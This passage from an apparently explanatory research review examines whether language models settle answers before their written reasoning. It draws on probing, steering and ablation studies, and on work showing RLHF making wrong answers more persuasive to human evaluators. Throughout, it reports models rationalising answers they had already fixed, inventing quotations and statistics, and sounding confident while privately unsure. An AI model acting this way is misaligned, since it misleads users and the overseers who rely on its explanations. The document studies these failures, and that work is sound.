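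In one example, Qwen's explanation changed with the order. Qwen was asked what some orange vehicles at an airport were for, and the correct option was "air traffic". When it gave its rationale first, it wrote that the vehicles were not shuttles for passengers, but then chose "shuttle" anyway. When it answered first, it chose "shuttle" and then wrote that the vehicles appeared to be small shuttles or service vehicles. Both answers were wrong, but only the explanation written after the answer supported it. The first output also shows that a model can choose an answthat contradicts the reasoning it has just written.

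Liang and colleagues measure how often a model gives the same answer whether it answers first or reasons first, and treat a high score as a sign that its explanations reflect how it reached the answer. This is hard to accept, because a model that never used its explanations would get a perfect score, and a model would lose points if reasoning first improved its answer. On captions that matched the second image, LLaVA gave the same answer in both orders 98.7% of the time but was right in only 0.8% of cases, because it nearly always picked the first image.

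### When the answer is printed last but fixed first

Masked diffusion models don't have to write from left to right, so they may finalize the answer at the end of a response before the reasoning that precedes it. *Answer First, Reason Later* measures how often this happens, counting a response as answer-first if the answer was final before at least half of the reasoning was.

The model LLaDA-8B did this in 15.9% of its responses to 1,069 GSM8K problems when the prompt asked only that it finish with the answer. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the figure to 24.5%, and accuracy fell from 76.9% to 74.3%. The researchers then let the model finalize only tokens near the left edge of the unfinished text, so it had to work roughly from left to right. Accuracy rose to 82.5% without the extra sentence and 83.2% with it. So a prompt that reliably makes the reasoning appear before the answer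 can make this kind of model more likely to decide the answer first.

Part of the harm comes from using tokens on reasoning that comes too late to affect the answer. On competition maths problems with a limit of 512 tokens, LLaDA-8B fixed its answer first in 73.9% of responses and wrote most of its reasoning afterwards. Generating text from left to right improved accuracy by 8.1 points. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model wrote very little after fixing its answer, and the improvement was only 0.4 points. Dream-7B rarely wrote much after fixing its answer at any token limit, which may be because its developers started from an autoregressive model.

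The paper's most direct test changes only when the model fills in its answer. The researchers turned 640 GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions and reserved one position at the end of the output for the letter of the answer. They stopped the model from filling that position until about halfway through generation. As a control, they held back a single reasoning token that would have become permanent at about the same time as the answer.

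| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

The prompt, the printed layout and the amount of text were the same in all three conditions, so settling the answer early caused some of the errors. But the reserved position itself seems to make early settling more likely. Dream-7B normally fixed its answers 42% of the way through on free-form maths, but within the first 1% when it had a reserved position. The tasks also differed, so the layout may not be the only reason. The measurements also do not show whether the reasoning written after a wrong answer was false.

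*Answer First, Reason Later* cites a result from Yu and colleagues showing that a diffusion model may settle a difficult answer after its reasoning, even when the prompt asks it to print the answer first.

### How a later justification can improve an answer

Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, found, however, that asking for an explanation after the answer often improves accuracy. They added one instruction to ordinary questions: "State the final answer immediately as 'Answer: [X]', then justify it." They tested 13 models on nine benchmarks with thinking modes off. Accuracy was higher with the added instruction than when asking for the answer alone in 99 of the 117 combinations of model and benchmark.

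Some of the gains were large. Qwen3.5 9B rose from 43.6% to 58.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 60.9% to 70.6% on a collection of reasoning puzzles. But GPT-5.4-Mini never gained more than 2.3 points. The reported average improvement of 15.6% is relative to each model's starting score, so a small gain from a low score can look big. For example, Llama 3.1 8B doubled its score on one maths competition by going from 1.4% to 2.9%.

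The justification can't have contributed to the answer directly, because the model had not written it yet. Software can even stop the model straight after the answer and keep the gain. What differs is the prompt:

Answer alone: p(A | Q)

Answer with a justification to follow: p(A | Q, instruction to justify)

Sin and colleagues suggest that a model prepares for later tokens while it computes the current one, so having to justify the answer afterward changes how the model arrives at it. Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared in a similar way when it chose a rhyme before beginning the line. Sin and colleagues also tried asking for a summary or a confidence rating after the answer. Asking for a justification worked best, averaging 35.9% on GPQA, compared with 34.5% for the rating and 32.6% for the summary. The differences were smaller on two other benchmarks.

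Another experiment fits the same explanation. Sin and colleagues trained ten open models to write justifications for correct answers, without training them on the answers. This raised accuracy above that of the prompt alone in 66 of 90 combinations. But they did not examine the models' internal workings, so the mechanism is still a hypothesis.

Sin and colleagues mainly compared their method with a bare answer. They did not directly compare it with reasoning first, because they wanted to improve fast answers that use little compute, and they say that problems requiring a long search may still need reasoning beforehand. Asking for a justification raised their ten open models' scores on GSM8K by an average of only 0.1 points. This agrees with a 2022 control by Wei and colleagues, in which putting the reasoning after the answer left LaMDA's score about where it started. In the same study, putting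 the reasoning *before* the answer raised the GSM8K score of PaLM 540B, a larger Google model, from 17.9% to 56.9%. The models are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap between the gains is very wide.

Higher accuracy does not necessarily mean fewer snowballed claims. A wrong answer given without a justification contains no false support. Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to justify its answers raised its accuracy on one set of competition problems from 19.6% to 24.0%. It still got 76% of them wrong, and each of those wrong answers now comes with a justification unless the software stops the model early. Sin and colleagues scored only the answers, so nobody knows how many of the justifications contained claims that the model would reject in a new session.

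### Where models still answer first

Models with a thinking mode still answer before reasoning when that mode is off. Developers may turn it off to save tokens, since reasoning models use around ten times as many, according to Sin and colleagues. They can also turn it off accidentally. Jo reports that setting the temperature for Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Anthropic's API disables its thinking mode.

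Fixed forms can also put the answer first. A customer-service tool might require a decision and then a reason, and a model that marks essays might have to give a score before its comments. If thinking is on, the model can work out what to put in the first field before filling in the form. Otherwise, it can reason in writing before it commits to an answer only if the reasoning field comes first.

Style rules can have the same effect, and may have done so in the interview app. Users like to see the conclusion at the top, and many apps display text as the model produces it, so someone who asked about the car wash would have read "Walk" before the correction. A developer can avoid this by having the model write its reasoning first and then showing the answer above it, though the user has to wait longer.

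## Whether the answer is settled before the written reasoning begins

Writing the reasoning first can prevent an error only if the reasoning can still change the answer. By the end of the question, a model may already lean so strongly towards "no" that any reasoning it writes will end in that answer. The reasoning is then post-hoc even though it comes before the answer, and any false claims in it support an answer the model hasn't written yet. Researchers can't tell this from the order of the text, so they have to interfere with the reasoning or look inside the network.

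### Cutting, reading and steering

One method is to keep only the first few sentences of the reasoning, add a phrase such as "So the best answer is:" and record the model's answer. Repeating this with later cuts shows where the answer stops changing, and removing all the reasoning shows what the model answers without it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) cites experiments of this kind by Lanham and colleagues from 2023, in which larger models sometimes gave final answers that did not depend on their written reasoning. However, the added phrase forces an answer from a model that might have continued reasoning. A model that gives the same answer after the cut may also have worked it out only at that moment.

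Another method reads the answer from inside the model. As a transformer processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, in this case the answer that the model will eventually give. For the simplest kind, they average the activations from questions that the model goes on to answer "yes", do the same for "no", and subtract:

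w = μ_yes − μ_no

The result, w, is a direction in activation space. The more closely a new question's activations point along w, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes".

A probe only observes. To test whether the direction has any influence, researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of w to its activations x while it writes:

x̃ = x + αw

Here α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes towards "no". If the push changes the answer more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction does, then w has some effect on the answer.

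### Decoding the answer before any reasoning

Cox and colleagues applied all three methods to five small chat models from 2024. The models answered four types of yes/no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone), whether a conclusion follows from a short description, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt included four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers read the activations at that last colon, before the model had written anything.

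The table gives each probe's AUC, the probability that the probe scores a question the model goes on to answer "yes" higher than one it goes on to answer "no". A useless probe would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one an AUC of 1.

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
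| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logic | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

The highest scores are too high for a probe that detects only the *correct* answer, though such a probe could still do well because the models are usually right. Gemma 2 9B answered 87.8% of the anachronism questions correctly. If its mistakes were spread evenly over both answers, a probe that detected only the correct answer would have an AUC of about 0.88. The actual AUC was 0.999, so the probe also predicted the model's mistakes.

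The probes did worst on logic, the task where written reasoning helped most. Writing out its reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logic from 65.4% to 89.6%, but on anachronisms only from 87.4% to 87.8%. One would expect this if the models worked out the logic answers as they wrote but had the other answers before they began.

Cox and colleagues then took 50 correct answers for each model and task and changed the reasoning before them. In one version they replaced it with an ellipsis. In the other, GPT-5 edited it lightly to imply the opposite answer without stating it. Each cell below gives the percentage of answers that changed with the ellipsis, then with the misleading edit.

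| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 4 / 52 | 2 / 70 | 14 / 62 | 10 / 78 | 6 / 78 |
| Social | 2 / 10 | 0 / 18 | 2 / 12 | 0 / 38 | 0 / 14 |
| Sports | 10 / 28 | 52 / 54 | 32 / 16 | 16 / 38 | 10 / 42 |
| Logic | 2 / 40 | 20 / 38 | 0 / 18 | 0 / 30 | 10 / 36 |

On anachronisms, the probe could predict nearly every answer, and removing the reasoning made little difference. Yet misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model. Contrary reasoning could therefore overturn these early answers, but the models rarely wrote such reasoning themselves.

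The logic results are harder to interpret. Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of the answers, which suggests the models didn't need it, but the probes found only a weak trace of the answer before the reasoning began. The models may have solved these problems at the moment they had to answer. They may also have encoded the answer earlier in a way that a single direction can't capture. The sample could have contributed too, since it contained only questions the models had answered correctly.

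### Pushing a model towards the wrong answer

In the steering experiment, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the opposite answer at every token it wrote. They plot the flip rates as curves but don't list the values. In all 20 combinations of model and task, pushing along w flipped more answers than pushing equally hard in a random direction at right angles to it. Random pushes also flipped answers, but the rate levelled off at around half, as one would expect if they had reduced the model to guessing. The gap was widest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because random pushes disrupted these larger models less.

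The researchers had GPT-5-mini classify the reasoning behind the flipped answers. It looked for two faults: a false premise, and a conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises. In a random sample of 200 cases, it found:

- 47 with a false premise that supported the wrong answer, which the paper calls confabulation
- 40 with true premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them, which it calls non-entailment
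- 108 with both faults
- 5 with neither

This sample mixes all the models, tasks and steering strengths. The share with both faults was consistently higher on logic and grew as the steering got stronger. The labels are also somewhat unreliable, because GPT-5-mini changed its label in 37 of the 200 cases when it classified them again.

In one confabulation, Qwen 2.5 1.5B was asked whether Ada could have come first in a golf tournament where Mya finished below her and Mel finished above her. The steered model wrote that Mel finished above Ada, "which means Ada finished above Mel", and concluded that Ada could have come first. In a case of non-entailment, Gemma 2 2B correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

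The golf example looks a lot like GPT-4's invented flights, except that the false claim comes before the answer it supports. If the unsteered model rejected the claim in a new session, that would suggest that snowballing can start from an answer the model has not yet written. Cox and colleagues did not run the separate-question test on these claims.

The false premises may have another explanation. When the researchers translated the directions into words, they found general concepts such as "impossible" rather than answer labels. A push towards "plausible" might make the model misjudge the facts, and the wrong answer would then follow normally from its reasoning. Cox and colleagues cite the non-entailment cases as evidence against this, because the answer changed there while the premises stayed true. But they acknowledge that the push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so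 it may have changed that word directly. Stopping the push just before the answer would help separate these explanations.

### Rationalising without any steering

Nobody steers a model in ordinary use, so it matters whether the same thing happens without steering. Cox and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models gave convincing but misleading reasons for biased answers. According to Jo's summary in *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), something in the prompt changed the answer and the explanation omitted it.

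Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found that models rationalise answers even without a planted cue. In one of their examples, repeated by Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, a model answered "yes" when asked whether the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and "yes" again to the reverse question. At least one answer must be wrong, so the reasoning for it must contain a false claim or a logical gap. According to Cox and colleagues, the models leaned systematically towards "yes" or "no" on such pairs and justified whichever answer resulted. The default guesses that complicate the prime-number tests could therefore also shape reasoning that comes before an answer.

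Yang and colleagues tested eight open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. Every model sometimes wrote in its thinking block that it was unsure or guessing, then gave the user a confident explanation for the same answer. Such an explanation misleads the user about the model's confidence, even if it contains no false statement about the question.

### A thinking mode that seemed to help

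*Committed Before Reasoning* returns to the puzzle about walking or driving to a car wash, this time with Qwen3-8B, an open model whose thinking mode users can switch on or off. Jo sampled 20 responses for each of five system prompts in each mode.

Thinking seemed to help in the first run, which had a limit of 1,024 tokens and counted responses without an answer as "not wrong". Between 45% and 95% of thinking-mode responses recommended walking, depending on the prompt, but 35 made no recommendation. Jo read these and found that 31 had hit the limit in the middle of the thinking block. Jo then reran the whole thinking arm with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which no response reached. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers after this correction.

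| System prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 85 |
| Role | 90 | 90 |
| Role and four-step answer structure | 100 | 100 |
| Role and user profile | 100 | 85 |
| All of these | 100 | 85 |

The error rate averaged 95% without thinking and 89% with it across the five prompts. Even the profile's statement that the car was parked in the user's driveway didn't prevent most of the errors. The four-step structure had helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same puzzle, but Qwen3-8B got it wrong every time when using it.

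These error rates show that thinking seldom corrected the answer. They can't show that the answer came first, because a model that misunderstood the problem could also reach "walk" through its reasoning. In one response that Jo describes, the thinking block treats the question as a matter of weather and effort. It mentions once that the car might already be near the car wash, without establishing where the car is.

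Jo therefore looked for the answer in the activations, using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer plain-English questions about activations it is given. Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle read "walk" in 15 of 22 responses, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated prompts on topics such as recipes and philosophy. Six of the 22 responses went on to recommend driving, and the oracle read "walk" in five of them. This would fit a model that starts out leaning toward recommending walking and occasionally switches to driving.

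Jo calls this evidence preliminary. It comes from one model, one puzzle and a few responses, and the oracle's accuracy depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the activations already included the recommendation, the oracle identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases if asked to choose between walking and driving, but in only 2 of 16 if asked what answer the model would give. Any gain in clarity between the start of the response and the point just before the recommendation could also be due to chance. The comparison prompts weren't about travel, so the oracle might have been detecting the idea of a short trip rather than the model's answer. A similar question that the model reliably answers with "drive" would be a better control.

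### Puzzles where the answer takes shape during the reasoning

In Hou and Tang's *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), the answer formed much later. They gave open models puzzles in which five entities each take one of five values. A list of exclusions, such as "E1 is not in V2", leaves up to six valid solutions. The model may give any of them, so researchers can see when it settles on one over the others.

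For 24 puzzles per model, Hou and Tang took a valid response and cut its reasoning at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length. They let the model continue reasoning 16 times from each cut, rather than forcing an answer there, and measured the share of continuations that reached the original solution. The table shows the median point in the reasoning at which this share first reached 90%.

| Model | Puzzles with 4 solutions | Puzzles with 6 solutions |
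|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40% | 70% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 50% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80% | 80% |

The share rose most noticeably when a model first tried out a value, as in "Suppose E4 = V2". Between the cut before that point and the cut after it, the share rose by 44 points for Qwen, 18 for Olmo and 11 for gpt-oss. Hou and Tang describe this analysis as exploratory.

Several differences between the tasks could explain why the answer forms so much later here than in the anachronism questions. The most important is probably how much of the task a model can do without writing anything down. A model can tell that an iPhone at Iwo Jima is out of place by recalling the dates of both, but the puzzles require it to combine many exclusions and sometimes undo a choice. When Hou and Tang made the models answer without written reasoning, the share of valid answers fell by 57 to 86 percentage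 points. That test also limited the answer to 48 tokens and supplied its opening words, so the lack of reasoning may not explain the whole drop. The logic results in Cox and colleagues' study also support this explanation, and that study used the same models and method for every task.

Unlike the constraint puzzles, the car-wash puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. It needs very little calculation, but more reasoning can't help until the model notices what is wrong with that answer. The measurements also differ, because predicting a yes or no is much easier than predicting all five values in a solution.

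Even in the constraint puzzles, the outcome was partly predictable from the start. On puzzles with six solutions, each model's most common solution made up 58% to 72% of its valid answers. Hou and Tang could often predict a model's solution by filling in the entity with the fewest remaining options first and trying values in the order listed. On new puzzles, this rule matched 44% to 49% of the three main models' responses. The rule uses only the puzzle, so predicting an answer in advance doesn't mean that the model has already computed it.

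### Large reasoning models

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in the reasoning, the researchers tried to predict the final answer with a probe, by forcing the model to answer, and by having Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far. If the probe can predict the answer long before the text reveals it, at least some of the reasoning in between was written after the model had settled on its answer.

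On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, the probe was accurate from early on, while the text revealed little about the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which has harder science questions, all three methods started near chance for DeepSeek-R1 and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the text reader improved during the reasoning, with a difference of zero meaning that they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

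In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence in the answer was at least 90% from the first step to the last. These responses had 0.020 changes of direction per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. So when the model wrote that it was reconsidering, it was usually uncertain about the answer.

A high probe reading partway through the reasoning isn't necessarily final, though. One question was about what a piece of code would print in Python 3. The probe initially gave 90% confidence to the answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38, the difference between the versions came up in the reasoning, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

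Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made models answer partway through their reasoning to find the sentence that most raised their confidence in their answer. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics, that sentence typically raised confidence 4.6 times as much as the next most influential one. Gemma 4 26B often reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Later sentences often rechecked the answer but hardly ever changed it, which is similar to what Kang and colleagues had found for reasoning after a first answer.

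Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before this point and discarded everything after it, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers after it, the model kept its answer in 95%. The comparison isn't quite even, because in the second case the model could still read the unaltered reasoning before that point.

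This study can't show how often a model settles on an answer before any reasoning, because Scalena and colleagues left out every response where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and those are the cases where an answer is most likely to be settled early. The exclusion may also help explain why the two studies disagree. Boppana and colleagues found that question difficulty largely determined how early an answer formed, whereas Scalena and colleagues, who had removed many of the easy questions, found that the model family mattered more.

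Models may also choose actions early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call a software tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The model then often justified the new decision in its written reasoning instead of resisting it.

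### What a probe can show about cause

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the answer, but not that the model uses it. For example, when Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, the probe's AUC on anachronisms was above 0.9 before any reasoning. Yet steering along the probe's direction flipped hardly more answers than random pushes did. They suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they have written, though a different kind of steering might have worked.

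Researchers may also decode an answer that the model wouldn't give if asked at that point. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared probe readings with the answers models gave when asked directly partway through a calculation. Probes could read information about carried digits at several points, but the models' answers kept changing and usually became reliably correct only near the end. The paper recommends checking probe readings against the answer the model prefers, whether that preference lasts, and what happens when someone intervenes.

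A failed probe is also weak evidence. Boppana and colleagues found that simple probes reading one token at a time performed close to chance, while probes that combined information from many tokens predicted the same answers well. The weak signal that Cox and colleagues found on logic might therefore have been stronger with a different probe.

Steering gives stronger evidence of a cause, but it often pushes the model harder than anything in normal use would. To connect early commitment with snowballing, researchers could study wrong answers that models give without steering. Among questions of similar difficulty, they could compare cases where a probe predicts the wrong answer before the reasoning begins with cases where it doesn't, using the separate-question test to count the snowballed claims in each group. Steering the model only while it reads the question would then test whether the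 early leaning produces the false claims.

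## What approval training and other training do to the effect

Approval training could make snowballing worse. Suppose a rater has one minute to judge two replies about whether 9677 is prime. The first says that it isn't, because it equals 13 × 745. This reply looks complete, and the rater has to do the multiplication to find the mistake. The second also begins with "No", but then tries some possible factors, finds that none work and correctly concludes that 9677 is prime. Its opening mistake is obvious. If raters prefer the first reply, a reward model that imitates their ratings will score it higher too. Training against that reward model will make language models defend early mistakes more often and withdraw them less often.

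Any of these steps could fail. Raters might check the arithmetic, or they might like a model that corrects itself. Approval training could also make the first answer right more often, which would leave fewer errors to defend.

### How a small preference could grow

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, explains that approval training scores complete responses, whereas the earlier stage of teaching a model to follow instructions adjusts its predictions one token at a time. An answer and its defence therefore share one score. The usual method also penalises the model for drifting from its starting behaviour, and a number β sets the size of the penalty. In theory, the best model under these terms gives a response y to a prompt x the probability

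P_after(y | x) ∝ P_before(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where r is the reward model's score. Now take two responses that begin with the same wrong answer. One defends it (D) and the other withdraws it (W). Their relative odds become

P_after(D) / P_after(W) = P_before(D) / P_before(W) × exp((r_D − r_W) / β)

Suppose the model initially defends the answer four times for every time it withdraws it, so that withdrawals make up 20% of these responses. If the reward model scores the defence higher by β, the odds of defending rise from 4:1 to about 11:1, and withdrawals fall to about 8%. If it scores the withdrawal higher by β, withdrawals rise to about 40%. Real training only approximates this result, but the direction of the effect depends entirely on which response the reward model scores higher.

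### Approval before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how people judged a model's answers before and after approval training. Their question-answering test used passages of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, they kept the correct option and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. In the outputs they print, the model states its choice first, in a sentence such as "I think Answer B is right."

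The researchers first trained Llama 2 7B on 531 examples of the task, then trained it further against each of two reward models. The general reward model was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments for this kind of question.

The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's output, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. They judged 250 questions in all, without knowing whether an output came from before or after the training.

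| Reward model | Change in approval of all answers | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. Evaluators spent the full three minutes on outputs from both stages, so they had not become careless. The error rate rose for 76% of evaluators with the general reward model and for 71% with the task-specific one.

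Approval of wrong answers rose much more than approval overall. If about half the answers were wrong, a 24-point rise in approval of those answers would alone add 12 points to overall approval. With the task-specific reward model, overall approval rose by only 6.0 points, so evaluators probably approved fewer of the correct answers after training. This estimate is rough because the last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The scoring counted "I'm not sure" as disapproval, so an evaluator who was unsure about a correct answer added to the error rate.

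After training, people approved 65% to 70% of wrong answers that came with an argument. This suggests that withdrawing a wrong answer would earn a model more approval than defending it only if people approved more than that share of withdrawals. Before training, the threshold would have been 41% to 47%. Wen and colleagues did not collect ratings of withdrawn answers.

### Arguments that stopped contradicting themselves

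The result closest to snowballing is a change in the model's arguments. Before approval training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. One evaluator complained that in such an output "the argument is for both points". After the training, its arguments for wrong answers were more coherent, and evaluators found them more convincing.

The model invented evidence before and after the training, but the earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. When asked what would follow from redirecting money towards open-access journals, the model wrongly chose the option that publishers would have more funds. After training, it supported this with made-up quotations, including a claim that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the UK economy. An evaluator accepted the answer because of the statistics. Even if the figures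 had been real, they would not have shown that publishers gained, because they concerned the national economy.

Wen and colleagues base this comparison on sample outputs and evaluators' comments. They do not count how many arguments changed sides before and after training, so the size of the difference is unknown. An argument may also change sides because the model failed to stay consistent, not because it retracted its answer. Readers can still take the contradiction as a warning, which they lose when the argument is consistent.

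The researchers also trained the model with a reward for choosing the correct option, regardless of the argument it gave. Evaluators judged the results on 160 of the questions. The model chose correctly more often, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the reward models. The arguments were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure. This supports the idea that the approval-based reward made the arguments more persuasive. It doesn't show that a reward for correctness made them more truthful, since evaluators may have rejected the wrong answers only because the arguments were poor.

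### A model that could not see the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind these experiments and concluded that major bugs could explain much of the result. During training, the software cut each story to a few hundred tokens. The reviewers had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it judged that about 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the cut version. The reward model received the question, the options and the argument, but none of the story.

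A model in this position gains little by looking for the right answer. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time, "A" in some runs and "B" in others. Wen and colleagues released a model from before approval training, and it already chose "B" for 88.5% of questions. Once a model almost always picked the same letter, training could improve only its argument, which the reward model could judge only by how it sounded.

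Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original setup. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. This counts against their claim that the missing text alone caused the fall. The newer model or the reasoning must have helped prevent it.

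Their experiment also shows how approval training could reduce snowballing even if it makes the model more likely to defend each error. Wrong answers fell from 51% to 28% of the total, so the number of defended errors would rise only if the share of errors that the model defends grew by a factor of more than about 1.8. However, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators or test the task-specific reward model, and they report only accuracy and reward. The arguments for the remaining 28% might have become just as misleading as those in the original study.

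The original researchers defended their setup in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They argue that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that real raters don't have time to check every answer against a long article. The second point has some merit, because a rater who doesn't open the source can judge only whether the argument sounds right. But a rater who checks even some of the time pushes training towards true claims, which a reward model with no access to the story cannot do.

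Because the stories were cut, the model may not have seen the relevant passage. If it didn't, many of its invented quotations were ordinary hallucinations caused by missing information, not snowballed claims. The study therefore shows that training can make unsupported arguments more persuasive when the reward process can't verify the facts, but not that training makes a model defend an answer against its own knowledge. Wen and colleagues did not ask the model about the claims separately or compare answer-first with reasoning-first outputs.

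### What reward models respond to

Part of the hypothesis is about what raters like. Wen and colleagues cite 2023 work by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo as evidence that people approve flawed responses when the writing is assertive. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) uses a similar idea in its causal model of how reward models learn. It assumes that features such as familiar phrases and the length of a step affect both the reasoning a model writes and the score that annotators give it. The paper takes this assumption from other work and does not measure the effect. If the assumption holds, a reward model trained on those scores would score style as well as logic.

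In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reward models for mathematics by removing the question, swapping it for another, changing its numbers or deleting parts of the solution. Removing the question altered the scores least, while changing its numbers or deleting steps of the solution had larger effects.

They also used the reward models to choose the best of several solutions. In the table, "one attempt" is the average accuracy on four sets of maths problems without this selection. The Qwen model had 16 attempts to choose from and the Llama model had eight.

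| Model solving the problems | One attempt | Chosen with the question | Chosen without it | Chosen with a different question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |

Without the question, the reward models kept about 80% of the gain for Qwen and 70% for Llama. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent. But a worked solution usually repeats the numbers from the question, so a reward model could check much of the working without the question. With Llama, giving the reward model the wrong question eliminated the gain, so it does compare the solution with the question when it has one.

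A reward model that prefers coherent solutions would not necessarily favour a snowballed claim. If it checked the working, it would penalise "9677 = 13 × 745", because the multiplication is wrong whatever the question was. A preference for coherence would favour a solution that starts from a misreading of the question but is otherwise correct. These reward models also learned from labels of correct and incorrect solutions, so the results are weak evidence about models trained on human approval. A direct test would give a reward model pairs of replies with the same wrong first answer, one defending it and one withdrawing it, and compare their scores.

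### Separating the stages of training

Comparing a finished chat model with its base model would not isolate the effect of approval training, because a difference in snowballing could come from any stage of the training in between. Lambert divides this training into three stages. Instruction tuning teaches a model the format of questions and answers. Preference tuning, which includes approval training, mostly shapes its style. A newer stage rewards answers that software can check.

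The starting model also behaves too differently from the trained one for a simple comparison. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only learned to predict text, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with "George W. Bush" and then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through all of this further training, named Bush and added the dates of his two terms. A model that changes the subject after answering has little chance to defend its answer. Later training may therefore create some opportunities for snowballing just by teaching models to give reasons.

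The comparison needs saved versions of one model from immediately before and after preference tuning. Since the two versions would make different mistakes, the experimenter should plant the same wrong answers in both and let them continue. The separate-question test, with true claims included as a control, would show how many of the supporting claims each version rejects. Running the whole experiment in both output orders would show whether approval training has a larger effect when the answer comes first.

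### Rewards for correct answers

Where software can check the final answer, a reward need not depend on how convincing a response looks. A model then gains by replacing its answer whenever

P(new answer is correct) > P(old answer is correct)

and a visible change of mind costs nothing. This should favour withdrawals, and models with a thinking mode do make many of them. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, left such models out of their study of withdrawn answers for this reason. Frequent second thoughts are not the same as frequent corrections, though. Kang and colleagues found that reasoning after the first answer usually left it unchanged.

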